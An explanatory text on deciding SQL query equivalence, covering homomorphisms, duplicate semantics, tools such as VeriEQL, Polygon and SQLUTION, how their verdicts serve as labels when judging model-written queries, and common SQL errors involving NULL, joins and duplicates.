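A homomorphism from one query to another is a way of replacing the variables in the first query's pattern so that every row becomes a row of the second query's pattern. Fixed values such as "pen" must stay the same, and the first query's output must become the second's.

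Chandra and Merlin proved that two conjunctive queries are equivalent exactly when there are homomorphisms between them in both directions. The homomorphism from "Pens and anything" to "Pens" keeps d and replaces x with "pen", so both rows become (d, pen). The homomorphism in the other direction just keeps d. The two queries are therefore equivalent, which makes sense because a department that sells pens always sells something.

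A homomorphism in one direction shows containment, which means that one query's results are always among the other's. Mapping d to itself gives a homomorphism from "Pens" to "Pens and pencils", so every department that sells both items is also in the results of "Pens". There is no homomorphism in the other direction, because the "Pens" pattern has no row that (d, pencil) could map to. The two queries are therefore not equivalent.

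A homomorphism from "Pens" to "Pens and pencils" guarantees containment because it maps the pattern for "Pens" into the pattern for "Pens and pencils". Any rows that match the pattern for "Pens and pencils" therefore include a match for "Pens", so "Pens" returns the same department as "Pens and pencils" does for those rows.

For the converse, treat a query's pattern as a tiny database. The pattern for "Pens" becomes a table with one row, (toys, pen). On this table, "Pens" returns toys and "Pens and pencils" returns nothing, so the row is a counterexample. If "Pens and pencils" had returned toys, the match between its pattern and the table would have been a homomorphism. A program can therefore decide equivalence by running each query on the other's pattern. It never needs a database with more rows than the pattern has.

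Equivalent queries can look very different. Chandra and Merlin begin with a yes-or-no query that has nine conditions on six variables, yet its answer is yes whenever the table contains any row, because all nine conditions can match the same row.

The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input, and the work may grow exponentially with the length of the queries. This matters little in practice because queries are short. If each of six variables has six possible replacements, there are only 46,656 combinations to try.

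### Counting duplicates

SQL keeps duplicate rows unless a query removes them, and the number of copies affects counts and sums. A query has set semantics if it ignores duplicates and bag semantics if it counts them. Without DISTINCT, the pen queries are no longer equivalent. If the toy department sells pens and pencils, "Pens" returns the department once, but join fan-out makes "Pens and anything" return it twice, once for each item.

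Chaudhuri and Vardi (1993) proved in *Optimization of Real Conjunctive Queries* that when duplicate rows count, conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of the variables and the order of the conditions. Even repeating a condition can change the result. If a table stores two identical copies of a row, a query that reads the table once returns two rows, and a query that joins the table to itself on every column returns four. If the stored tables contain no duplicates, as when each has a primary key, repeated conditions make no difference, and a program can delete them before comparing the queries.

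Deciding equivalence is therefore about as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, which most computer scientists think is easier than an NP-complete problem. Chaudhuri and Vardi didn't know whether any procedure could decide containment when duplicates count, and *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) lists the question as still open, but an oracle for query equivalence doesn't need to decide containment.

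### Queries that mix the two

Real SQL often removes duplicates in one part of a query and keeps them in another. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* gives an example with a customer table in which cid is the customer's ID:

```sql
-- Each name once
SELECT DISTINCT name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip';

-- Each name once per customer
SELECT v.name
FROM (SELECT DISTINCT c.name, c.cid
      FROM Customer c
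      WHERE c.type = 'vip') v;
```

"Each name once" and "Each name once per customer" return the same result on every database with one row, but they aren't equivalent. If the only customer is a VIP called Ana, both return Ana once, and if she isn't a VIP, both return nothing. With two VIP customers called Ana, the first query returns one row and the second returns two. Because each query reads the table once, one row would be enough to reveal any difference if both removed all duplicates or both kept them.

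The paper, published in September 2026, proves that the number of rows needed always has a limit for conjunctive queries that mix the two modes. If two such queries are not equivalent, they differ on some database with at most 2^w × |Q| rows in total. The two quantities are defined as follows:

- |Q| is the number of times the query uses a table, so a table joined to itself counts twice.
- w, the width, depends on counted columns, which are columns outside the output whose different values add copies to the result. It is the largest number of separate counted values in any one use of a table.

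If the two queries have different values of |Q| or w, the larger one applies.

In the VIP example, |Q| is 1. "Each name once per customer" has one counted column, cid, because each additional ID adds another copy of the name, while "Each name once" has none. So w is 1, and the limit is 2 × 1 = 2 rows, which is how many we needed.

The proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that N VIP customers share a name. "Each name once" returns it once and "Each name once per customer" returns it N times, so the difference is N − 1, which is zero when N is 1 but not when N is 2. With several counted values, the difference is a polynomial in several such numbers. The proof shows that if the queries are not equivalent, one of them has a pattern for which this polynomial has a term containing every number to the first power, and no term of higher degree. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such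 a polynomial is nonzero for at least one combination of 1s and 2s, so each counted variable needs only one or two values. A use of a table with w counted variables then produces at most 2^w rows, and there are |Q| such uses.

Wide tables could make this limit very large, but columns that neither query returns, joins on or compares can be merged into one. The paper illustrates this with three tables of orders, the items in each order, and products. One query returns a customer once for each different electronics product they have bought, and another returns the customer once for each electronics item in their orders. Merging the unused columns reduces w from 6 to 3, and the limit from 192 rows to 24. These queries need even fewer rows to show that they differ. Two order rows, two item rows and one product row are enough if a customer buys the same electronics product in two orders. Whether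 a much smaller general limit exists is an open question.

### Keys, foreign keys and comparisons

A rule in the schema can make two queries equivalent by ruling out every database on which they would differ. For example, a plain query that returns the name from every VIP row, duplicates included, is equivalent to "Each name once per customer" if cid is a primary key, because no ID can appear twice. Without that rule, the table could list a customer twice with different email addresses, and the plain query would return the name twice.

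Keys also lower the limit, because *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* then leaves out of its count any value that isn't in a key column. In the electronics example, the item table's key consists of an order ID and a product ID, so the exponent drops from 3 to 2 and the limit from 24 rows to 12.

Foreign keys don't change the exponent as long as the references never form a loop, but they can raise the limit, because a valid counterexample must include any rows that its other rows refer to. Every order needs a customer, so the customer table counts as a fourth table use, and the limit becomes 4 × 4 = 16. For queries that meet the paper's conditions on keys, deciding equivalence under these rules is NP-complete, as it is for conjunctive queries without duplicates. A program can look for suitable homomorphisms directly, and needs to build a database only if someone wants to see a counterexample.

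The conditions on keys exclude some ordinary queries. For example, they exclude a count of the customers who have placed an order, because the customer ID is not part of the order table's key. The paper leaves open whether any computable limit exists for such cases.

The limit also applies to several kinds of comparison with a fixed value, such as a total above 50. Comparisons between two columns qualify only if keys and the returned values determine both columns. The proofs for comparisons assume that another value lies between any two values, which is true of fractions but not of whole numbers. In a whole-number column, "more than 2" and "at least 3" select the same rows, but the paper's method would treat them as different.

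### What lies outside the limit

Many everyday SQL features fall outside the result:

- **Aggregation.** Counting rows is covered, because two queries give the same counts exactly when they return the same number of copies of each row. Sums and averages are not, and the paper names aggregation as the most important next step.
- **Negation.** The limit doesn't cover NOT EXISTS or EXCEPT. No future result can extend it to all queries with negation, because of the Turing machine argument.
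- **Arithmetic.** A query that multiplies price by quantity is outside the limit, even if it is otherwise conjunctive.
- **NULL.** The proofs assume that every comparison is either true or false, which doesn't hold for NULL. Outer joins are excluded too, because they fill in missing matches with NULL.

The result also assumes that stored tables contain no duplicate rows. Both answers to "How much has each customer spent?" use SUM, so even this simple question is outside the limit.

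### Certain labels or realistic queries

If experimenters restrict their tasks to a decidable class, a program can label every answer as equivalent or not equivalent to the reference query, so they don't have to discard unsettled cases or guess. If the reference query is right, any disagreement between the judge and the label is the judge's mistake. None of the other domains with test-based oracles offers this guarantee.

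Restricting a testbed to queries that a program can compare makes it less realistic. Ding and colleagues used 997 pairs of queries from Spider, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into SQL. The best earlier tool for finding counterexamples could handle only 716 of them, even though it doesn't try to prove equivalence on databases of every size. The classes of queries for which a program can always decide equivalence are narrower still. They lack most of the calculations that make database questions useful, and they exclude every mistake that involves NULL. Fan-out can still cause repeated rows or inflated counts in these classes, but not inflated sums.

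Restricting the tasks can also make them too easy. When duplicates count and the schema has no constraints, every correct conjunctive answer is the reference query with different names and a different order. A judge might do well just by learning to distrust extra joins. Declaring keys and foreign keys makes some extra joins harmless, so the judge has to work out whether a particular join matters. For example, joining each order to its customer changes nothing if every order has exactly one customer.

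Experimenters can use more realistic queries if they write the answers themselves. A counterexample proves an answer wrong whatever SQL features it uses, as Ben's unpaid balance did for the two SUM queries. To write right answers, they can start from the reference query and rewrite it in steps that they have proved don't change its results. The labels "right" and "wrong" are then certain, even though no program could decide equivalence for all queries of that kind.

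When models write the answers, some pairs of queries will have neither a proof of equivalence nor a counterexample, and dropping those pairs could bias the results. A correct answer that looks very different from the reference query is harder to prove equivalent, and it may also be harder for a person to judge. If so, the remaining sample would make the judge look better than they are. Experimenters should report how many answers they could not settle, and calculate the judge's score twice, once counting all of those answers as right and once counting them all as wrong.

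## How do SQL equivalence checkers work, and what do their verdicts prove?

No program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries, so tools for general SQL specialize in either proving equivalence or refuting it. A prover searches for a proof that two queries return the same result on every database. Finding one establishes that the queries are equivalent, but failing to find one leaves the question open. A bounded refuter searches all databases up to a certain size for one on which the results differ. Finding one shows that the queries are not equivalent, but if the search finds none, their results might still differ on a larger database.

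Papers on these tools confusingly call provers "sound" and bounded refuters "complete". Both terms assume a tool that is meant to approve equivalent pairs and reject the rest. A sound tool never approves an inequivalent pair, and a complete tool never rejects an equivalent one, so a "complete" bounded refuter can still approve inequivalent pairs. Ding and colleagues prove that their own complete verifier, SQLUTION, sometimes does.

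An experimenter who uses a checker as the oracle has to turn each verdict into a label for a model's answer:

| Verdict | What it establishes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | The answer and the reference query return the same result on every database | Correct |
| Counterexample found | They return different results on this database | Incorrect |
| None found up to size K | They return the same result on every database with at most K rows per table | Unknown |
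| Unsupported | Nothing | Unknown |
| Timed out | Nothing beyond the sizes already searched | Unknown |

These labels assume that the reference query is right. "None found" becomes "correct" only if a theorem guarantees that any two inequivalent queries of that kind differ on some database within the limit. Ding and colleagues note that bounded refuters report "equivalent" by default when they run out of time, so the wording of a tool's output can be misleading.

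### How a bounded refuter finds a counterexample

Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with a table of hotels that has three whole-number columns, id, star and price. They compare two queries:

```sql
-- Low-rated, then cheap
SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
UNION ALL
SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE price < 500;

-- Low-rated
SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4;
```

UNION ALL appends one result to another and keeps any duplicates, so "Low-rated, then cheap" returns a hotel twice if it meets both conditions. A bounded refuter can discover the difference in four steps:

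1. It creates a symbolic row, in which id, star and price are unknowns instead of particular numbers. A fourth unknown, either true or false, records whether the row exists. Together, the four unknowns represent every hotel table with at most one row.
2. It writes a formula for each query. "Low-rated, then cheap" can produce two output rows. One exists exactly when the hotel exists and has fewer than 4 stars, and the other exactly when the hotel exists and costs less than 500. "Low-rated" can produce only one row, under the star condition.
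3. It writes a formula that is true when the results differ, meaning that they have different numbers of rows or that some row appears more often in one than in the other.
4. It passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) One solution is a hotel with id 1, 3 stars and a price of 400. "Low-rated, then cheap" returns this hotel twice and "Low-rated" returns it once, so the solution is a counterexample database.

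If the solver shows that no values work, the refuter allows two rows in each table, then three, and continues until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The refuter also needs a formula for the schema's rules, or it will produce databases that the schema forbids. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on queries that users had submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice website. With the rules, its refuter, also called VeriEQL, found counterexamples for 3,586 pairs of queries, and running both queries confirmed 3,584 of them. Without the rules, it reported 11,390 counterexamples, of which 2,754 were genuine.

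The formulas soon become large. Even the formula for the hotel example has 179 variables and operators. A join of two tables with K rows each can produce K² rows, each with its own unknowns, and the final comparison has to count how often every row appears. For one pair of queries from the Spider benchmark, the formula had 2,916 parts when each table could hold at most one row and 18,001 when each could hold up to three.

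### Counting copies instead of listing rows

A U-expression describes a query more compactly. It is a function that takes any possible row t and returns the number of times t appears in the query's result. For the hotel queries, it needs only two ingredients. The first, hotel(t), is the number of copies of t in the table. The second is a condition in square brackets, which equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying by a condition filters rows, and adding two expressions has the effect of UNION ALL:

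- Low-rated, then cheap: f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [t.star < 4] + hotel(t) × [t.price < 500]
- Low-rated: f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [t.star < 4]

For the hotel with 3 stars and a price of 400, f₁ is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and f₂ is 1 × 1 = 1. The solver only needs to find a row where f₁(t) and f₂(t) differ to produce a counterexample. Their difference is hotel(t) × [t.price < 500], so any hotel that costs less than 500 works, whatever its rating. This formula has 26 variables and operators instead of 179, because the output rows no longer need separate unknowns.

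The same notation also makes some proofs very short. *Cosette* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two tables, R and S. One query combines the tables with UNION ALL and then applies a filter, b. The other filters each table first and then combines the results. Their expressions are b(t) × (R(t) + S(t)) and b(t) × S(t) + b(t) × R(t), which are equal by ordinary algebra. The proof covers tables of every size because it doesn't depend on how many rows they have. Earlier machine-checked proofs represented tables as lists, and according to *HoTTSQL* (2016), these quickly became complicated even for simple pairs of queries.

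The difficulty comes when a query drops columns, for example by returning only the star column. To count how often the rating 3 appears, we have to add up hotel(h) × [h.star = 3] over every possible hotel h, and there are infinitely many. An SMT solver cannot handle such a sum directly. Provers and bounded refuters deal with it differently.

*Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SQLSolver, a prover that translates these sums into a form of arithmetic that solvers can handle. The translation may admit values that no real database could produce. If the two expressions can't differ even with those values allowed, the queries are equivalent. If they can differ, the difference may come only from those values, so the result is inconclusive.

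SQLUTION instead limits each table to K distinct rows. All other rows contribute zero, so the infinite sum becomes an exact sum of K terms. Any solution is a real counterexample, but finding no solution rules out counterexamples only among tables within the limit.

SQLUTION limits the number of distinct rows to K, so even at K = 1 it can consider a table with several copies of the same row. For example, a query that returns every star rating and one that returns each rating once give different results on a table with two identical rows. SQLUTION can find such a table at K = 1, while a refuter that limits the total number of rows needs K = 2. If id is a primary key, the table can't contain identical rows, so SQLUTION has no advantage in this example.

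### From Cosette to SQLUTION

Cosette combined both approaches in 2017. It first searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, passes the pair of queries to a proof assistant. It returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unknown". One of its test cases was a famous database error called the COUNT bug. The original query finds parts whose stock equals the number of shipments before a certain date. A supposedly equivalent version first counts those shipments for each part, then joins the counts to the parts. If a part has no stock and no shipments, the original query returns it because both numbers are zero. The other version has no group for that part, so the join drops it. Cosette found a counterexample once it allowed two rows in the parts table.

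Later provers could handle more queries. SQLSolver proved 346 of 359 pairs equivalent, using pairs from the rules that two database systems use to rewrite queries. *QED* (Wang, Pan and Cheung, 2024) describes a prover that also handles NULL and the rules of a schema. It proved 299 of 444 pairs from an updated version of one of those collections, and 979 of 1,287 from another database system. These results may not carry over to answers written by models, because a rewriting rule makes one known change to a query, while a model's correct answer may have little in common with the reference query.

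VeriEQL extended bounded refutation to everyday SQL. Its benchmark contains 24,455 pairs of queries, nearly all of them LeetCode submissions matched with a correct solution. VeriEQL supported 77% of the LeetCode queries, while earlier tools supported less than 2%, mostly because they couldn't handle the schema's rules or features such as sorting.

VeriEQL can be slow, though, because its formula describes everything a query might do on tables of a given size. *Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives an example where the task is to list each invoice with the customer's name and number of contacts. The wrong query joins the customer table twice. If two customers share an email address, join fan-out makes it count the same contact more than once. The wrong query agrees with the correct one whenever each table has at most one row, and VeriEQL took 132 seconds to find a counterexample with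 two.

Zhao and colleagues' tool, Polygon, explores one part of the queries' possible behavior at a time. With two customers and two contacts, a join has four possible pairings, each of which either matches or doesn't, so there are 16 patterns. Polygon fixes some or all of the pattern and solves the resulting formula, which is much smaller. If there is no solution, it identifies which choices conflict and avoids that combination afterward. In the invoice example, the formula that produced the counterexample took 0.02 seconds to solve. Polygon eventually covers every pattern, so a search that finds no counterexample still rules them out up to the size limit.

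With one minute per pair, Polygon refuted 5,497 of the 24,455 pairs and VeriEQL refuted 3,177. In 98.1% of the pairs, LeetCode's tests had accepted the submitted query. Passing a professionally maintained set of tests is therefore weak evidence that a query is correct. He et al. investigated 17 LeetCode problems with faulty submissions and reported them to the company, which had confirmed and fixed 13 by publication. The tests often had no case with a NULL.

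### What SQLUTION adds

SQLUTION combines the bounded search of VeriEQL and Polygon with U-expressions. Ding and colleagues tested it on their 997 Spider pairs, each consisting of a query written by a language-model system and the benchmark's reference query. They labeled the pairs using existing provers and refuters, and checked by hand those the tools could not settle. Of the pairs, 726 were equivalent and 271 were not. SQLUTION supported all 997, while Polygon, an earlier tool, supported only 716. The table shows how many of the 271 inequivalent pairs each tool refuted as the size limit rose.

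| Rows allowed per table | VeriEQL | Polygon | SQLUTION (distinct rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 105 | 191 |
| 2 | 79 | 138 | 257 |
| 3 | 81 | 140 | 265 |
| 4 | 81 | 140 | 269 |

SQLUTION refuted the last two pairs when the limit reached 10. Most of its lead comes from supporting more of SQL, such as INTERSECT, which finds the rows that two results share, and EXCEPT, which finds the rows in the first result that are not in the second.

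U-expressions can't represent the order of rows, so SQLUTION needs other methods for sorted results. If a query returns the ten most expensive hotels, SQLUTION rewrites it to keep each hotel that has fewer than ten hotels more expensive than it. When both queries sort their results, SQLUTION uses the solver to look for two rows that the queries put in opposite orders.

SQLUTION is also faster than Polygon. On inequivalent Spider pairs that both tools support, its median time was 8 milliseconds, compared with 47 for Polygon. On tasks that involve 100 queries at once, it was 95 milliseconds, compared with 13.4 seconds. SQLUTION is faster mainly because its formulas are smaller. They typically had 86% fewer parts than Polygon's on Spider and 99% fewer on the larger tasks.

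At these speeds, an experimenter can check thousands of answers in minutes and give judges a small counterexample for each refuted one. The Spider results are less informative about correct answers, because SQLUTION found no counterexample for any of the 726 equivalent pairs but couldn't prove that none existed.

### When "checked" queries are not equivalent

VeriEQL reports a pair of queries as "checked" if it rules out counterexamples with at most one row per table and finds no larger one within ten minutes. He et al. inspected all 34 "checked" pairs in a collection drawn from earlier research papers and found that seven, about a fifth, were not equivalent.

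Two of the seven needed counterexamples with more than 1,000 rows. In one pair, the first query finds airlines with more than 1,000 flights on a single date. The second groups the flights by day of the month, so it counts March 5 and April 5 together. If the database has 1,000 flights or fewer, both queries return nothing. VeriEQL didn't get beyond 20 rows per table on any of the 34 pairs. Cosette refuted both pairs because it tries some larger tables before finishing the small ones.

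Someone who reads SQL could spot the difference between a date and a day of the month fairly quickly. If the experimenter had labeled "checked" answers as correct, a judge who correctly rejected this one would have lost a point.

A fifth is probably not typical, because when He and colleagues also examined 50 of the 14,905 "checked" LeetCode pairs, all 50 were equivalent. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, or nearly 900 pairs. VeriEQL had ruled out counterexamples with up to five rows per table for 71% of the "checked" LeetCode pairs, but with up to 100 rows for only 3%.

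In the Spider experiment, SQLUTION left 728 pairs unrefuted at a limit of four distinct rows, and all but two were equivalent. Of the 716 pairs Polygon supported, it left 576 unrefuted, and 22 of those were not equivalent. The reliability of "none found" therefore depends on the tool as well as the queries, so experimenters who want to use it as a label should measure its error rate on a sample of their own pairs. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* points out that Klopfenstein and colleagues count a model's query as correct if a search of up to five rows per table finds no counterexample, so their published accuracy figures may be somewhat too high.

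### Checking counterexamples and proofs

Counterexamples can be wrong too, but experimenters can easily test them by loading the database and running both queries. For five of the seven inequivalent pairs above, older tools produced counterexamples that didn't work. One possible cause is that a checker may model only part of SQL. VeriEQL, for instance, represents text and dates as whole numbers, and its only rule for a text function may be that equal inputs give equal outputs. The solver could then produce a counterexample that depends on the function returning a value it never actually returns.

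Occasionally, a counterexample seems to fail because of a bug in the database system. This happened with two of VeriEQL's LeetCode counterexamples, for which MySQL, a widely used database system, returned the same result for both queries. MySQL's developers confirmed the bug and classified it as serious. An experimenter can guard against such bugs by running the queries in a second database system.

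There is no equally simple test for a proof, which holds only for the version of SQL that the prover models. Cosette assumes that no column can contain NULL. Under that assumption, a query for hotels with fewer than 4 stars or at least 4 stars is equivalent to a query for all hotels, but in practice the first query leaves out any hotel whose rating is missing. Before using a proof to label an answer correct, an experimenter needs to know that the prover handles NULL and every other feature in the two queries.

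### What happens when experimenters discard unsettled pairs

Keeping only the pairs that a tool can settle makes a testbed easier, as the Spider results show. Polygon could handle 76% of the equivalent pairs but only 60% of the inequivalent ones. The system that wrote the queries disagreed with the reference query on 23% of the pairs that Polygon supported and 39% of those it didn't, so discarding the unsupported pairs would have removed questions that were, on average, harder for this system.

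Better tools reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. SQLUTION can't handle window functions, which calculate values such as rankings and running totals, or recursive queries, which can follow a chain of managers up a company. In a second test, based on Spark SQL's rewriting rules, it supported 110 of 127 query pairs. A judge's score on the supported pairs doesn't show how well it judges queries that use unsupported features.

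Whole types of mistakes can disappear in this way. Ding and colleagues began with 1,034 Spider pairs and dropped 37 as ambiguous because they sort by a column that may contain ties. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest hotel, and a model sorts them by price and returns the first. If two hotels share the lowest price, SQL doesn't specify which one the query returns. Excluding such cases is reasonable when testing a checker, but a judge ought to catch an overlooked tie.

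Timeouts mostly remove long queries and those that combine several difficult operations, because these produce the largest formulas. This affected a second benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built, in which each task is to find a database that separates a group of queries into two sets. To ensure that every task had a solution, they sorted the queries with VeriEQL and dropped those on which it timed out. Polygon solved 94% of the tasks that had 50 queries each, but its success rate might be much lower on the dropped queries.

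A query can be hard for a tool but not for a person, as the airline example shows. Long, nested queries are usually hard for both, however, so a judge will tend to score better on the pairs that remain.

The choice of tools also affects the balance of right and wrong answers. A bounded refuter can only label answers incorrect, except in the few classes with a known size limit, and a prover can only label them correct, so experimenters need both. Even then, provers tend to fail to verify correct answers that look unlike the reference query, so a judge could score well by approving answers that look familiar.

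The best remedy is to settle the remaining pairs by hand, as Ding and colleagues did for Spider. If there are too many, experts can check a random sample, and the experimenter can give those pairs extra weight so that they represent all the unsettled ones. The experimenter can also record which SQL features each discarded query used, to show readers which kinds of errors the experiment did not test.

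## Which SQL errors make a wrong query look right?

A database reports an error when a query breaks SQL's grammar or names a table that doesn't exist, but most wrong queries run normally. In *AskWise* (2026), two models wrote 470 queries whose results didn't match the reference answers, and 453 ran without an error. Such a query returns a table or a number of the kind the asker expected, so nothing on the screen suggests a mistake.

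Often the model has chosen the wrong table or column. Other mistakes come from missing values, joins and duplicates, which don't work the way most people expect. A query with one of these errors can return the right answer on one database and the wrong answer on another that differs by a single row.

### NOT IN and missing values

Because comparing NULL with anything gives unknown, a SQL condition has three possible values, which NOT, AND and OR combine like this:

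| A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Swapping A and B doesn't change the last two columns. "False AND unknown" is false whatever the missing value is, but "true AND unknown" is unknown because the result depends on that value.

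Suppose a third customer, Cleo, opens an account at the shop with id 3 and hasn't ordered anything yet. The sales manager asks which customers have no orders. Here are two ways to find out:

```sql
-- NOT IN (wrong)
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);

-- NOT EXISTS (right)
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders
                  WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id);
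```

Both return Cleo. Then a clerk sells something to a passer-by who has no account, and enters the order with a NULL customer_id.

| Orders table | NOT IN | NOT EXISTS |
|---|---|---|
| Every order has a customer | Cleo | Cleo |
| One order has a NULL customer | Nobody | Cleo |

For Cleo, the NOT IN condition now amounts to 3 <> 1 AND 3 <> 2 AND 3 <> NULL. The first two comparisons are true and the last is unknown, so the whole condition is unknown and the filter drops Cleo. One NULL in the list prevents NOT IN from being true for any customer. In the NOT EXISTS version, comparing Cleo's id with the NULL also gives unknown, but this only excludes the passer-by's order from the subquery's result. The subquery returns no orders for Cleo, so NOT EXISTS is true.

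The manager may well believe the wrong answer, because an empty list suggests that every customer has bought something.

Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, add a third version of the query that uses EXCEPT, which removes one result's rows from another. If table R contains 1 and NULL, and table S contains only NULL, then NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns both rows of R, and EXCEPT returns only 1, because it treats two NULLs as equal. They suggest that most people would call the three queries equivalent. Rules in the schema add another inconsistency because, unlike filters, they accept a row when their condition is unknown. For example, an order whose total is NULL passes a rule that every total must be above zero.

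They also report that replacing SQL's logic with ordinary true-or-false logic would change the meaning of only one query in TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard industry benchmarks. Experimenters who want to test judges on this kind of NULL error will probably have to write their own queries.

### Counting what isn't there

A LEFT JOIN keeps every row of the first table and puts NULL in the second table's columns where there is no match. An ordinary join, also called an INNER JOIN, drops the unmatched rows. To count each customer's orders without losing Cleo, a model might write this:

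```sql
SELECT customers.name, COUNT(*)
FROM customers
LEFT JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
GROUP BY customers.id, customers.name;
```

| Customer | COUNT(*) (wrong) | COUNT(orders.id) (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 |

Cleo has no orders, but the LEFT JOIN still gives Cleo one row, with NULLs in the order columns. COUNT(*) counts that row and returns 1, while COUNT(orders.id) skips NULLs and returns 0. The two versions agree if every customer has an order.

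The COUNT bug, which Cosette's creators used as a test case, also arises from customers with nothing to count. In 1982, Won Kim published a method for speeding up nested queries by rewriting them as joins. Ganski and Wong pointed out in *Optimization of Nested SQL Queries Revisited* (1987) that the method could change a query's result, according to Muralikrishna's *Improved Unnesting Algorithms for Join Aggregate SQL Queries*.

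Suppose the customers table has an extra column, order_count, which the shop updates by hand. The bookkeeper wants to know whose count is correct.

```sql
-- Nested (right)
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE order_count = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
                     WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id);

-- Rewritten (wrong)
SELECT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN (SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) AS n
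      FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id) counts
  ON counts.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE customers.order_count = counts.n;
```

If all three stored counts are correct, the nested query returns Ana, Ben and Cleo. The rewritten query leaves out Cleo, who has no orders and so no group for the join to match.

Gatterbauer and Sabale (2025), in *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language*, show the bug with one row in one table and none in the other. The correct rewriting uses a LEFT JOIN, then counts a column from the second table. With COUNT(*), Cleo's count would be 1, which doesn't match the stored 0, so Cleo would again be missing from the result.

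### Join fan-out

Now suppose the shop accepts payment in installments. It has one order for 100, paid in installments of 60 and 40, and one for 50, paid all at once. The manager asks for the total value of the orders with at least one payment.

```sql
-- Join (wrong)
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.id;

-- EXISTS (right)
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
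WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments
              WHERE payments.order_id = orders.id);
```

The join produces one row per payment:

| Order | orders.total | payments.amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 |
| First | 100 | 40 |
| Second | 50 | 50 |

The wrong query adds up the middle column and returns 250, while the right query counts each order once and returns 150. In the original shop database, where every order has exactly one payment, both return 95, so testing the query there would not reveal the error.

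Changing the sum to SUM(DISTINCT orders.total), which adds each different value once, gives the correct 150 only because the two orders have different totals. If both orders had been for 100, the query would return 100 instead of 200.

| Orders | SUM after join | SUM(DISTINCT) after join | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50, one payment each | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 in two payments, 50 in one | 250 | 150 | 150 |
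| 100 in two payments, 100 in one | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Experts can make this mistake too. Gatterbauer and Sabale found a formula in a 2001 paper on database theory that would count a salary only once if two employees in the same department earned the same amount. Writing SELECT DISTINCT at the start of the query doesn't correct the sum. Aref and colleagues explain that SQL removes duplicates only after computing it.

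Fan-out distorts other calculations less obviously. In the installments example, the average order value becomes 83.33 instead of 75, but it would fall below 75 if the customer had split the smaller order instead. The largest order is still 100, because repeating a value doesn't change the maximum.

*Grain Theory* (2026) shows how to detect the problem from the schema alone. A table's grain is whatever identifies one of its rows. The orders table has one row per order and the joined table has one row per payment, which is a finer grain, so order totals may repeat. The remedy is to aggregate before joining, for example by adding up each order's payments. But a warning about grain doesn't always mean the query is wrong. Summing payments.amount over the same three joined rows gives 150, which is correct, because each payment appears once.

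A join can also distort totals from both tables. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) describes an AI agent that has to report revenue and units sold. The agent joins a revenue table, with one row per order line, to a units table, with one row per shipment, matching them by customer only. A customer with three order lines and two shipments then has six rows, which doubles the revenue and triples the units.

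### Unmatched rows, ties, duplicates and types

Four more errors need only one or two rows to reveal them:

| Question | Wrong | Right | Revealing rows | Wrong and right results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many orders has each customer placed? | `JOIN orders` | `LEFT JOIN orders`, with `COUNT(orders.id)` | Cleo, with no orders | Cleo missing; Cleo with 0 |
| Which orders are the largest? | `ORDER BY total DESC LIMIT 1` | `WHERE total = (SELECT MAX(total) FROM orders)` | Two orders for 100 | One order; both orders |
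| How many customers have ordered? | `COUNT(DISTINCT customers.name)` | `COUNT(DISTINCT customers.id)` | Two customers called Ana, each with an order | 1; 2 |
| How much was the largest order, if totals are text? | `MAX(total)` | `MAX(CAST(total AS INTEGER))` | Orders for 100 and 50 | 50; 100 |

The choice between INNER and LEFT JOIN often depends on what the asker wants. In one case from *AskWise*, a model's query counted friends for each of the 16 students, including two with no friendship record. The reference queries used an inner join and listed only 14 students. Many people would prefer the model's version.

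Researchers disagree about ties for the same reason. *TAHOE* (2026) uses a query with LIMIT 1 as its main example of a semantic error, because the user wanted ties included. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, blame the question if it doesn't mention ties, and don't count such a query as wrong.

A query for the largest order can return the wrong one when amounts are stored as text, because text is sorted alphabetically and "50" comes after "100". Shen and colleagues found this error in a benchmark's own reference query for a question about the fastest racing driver, where "91.610" ranked above "257.320". Whole-number division can also produce wrong answers. SQLite, the database system behind the two benchmarks they studied, discards the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so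 one query returned 1 instead of 1.416.

SQLite also accepts some queries that look as if they should fail. The condition `customer_id = (SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ana')` works if there is one Ana. If there are two, SQLite compares customer_id with the first id it finds and ignores the other. Replacing = with IN fixes this.

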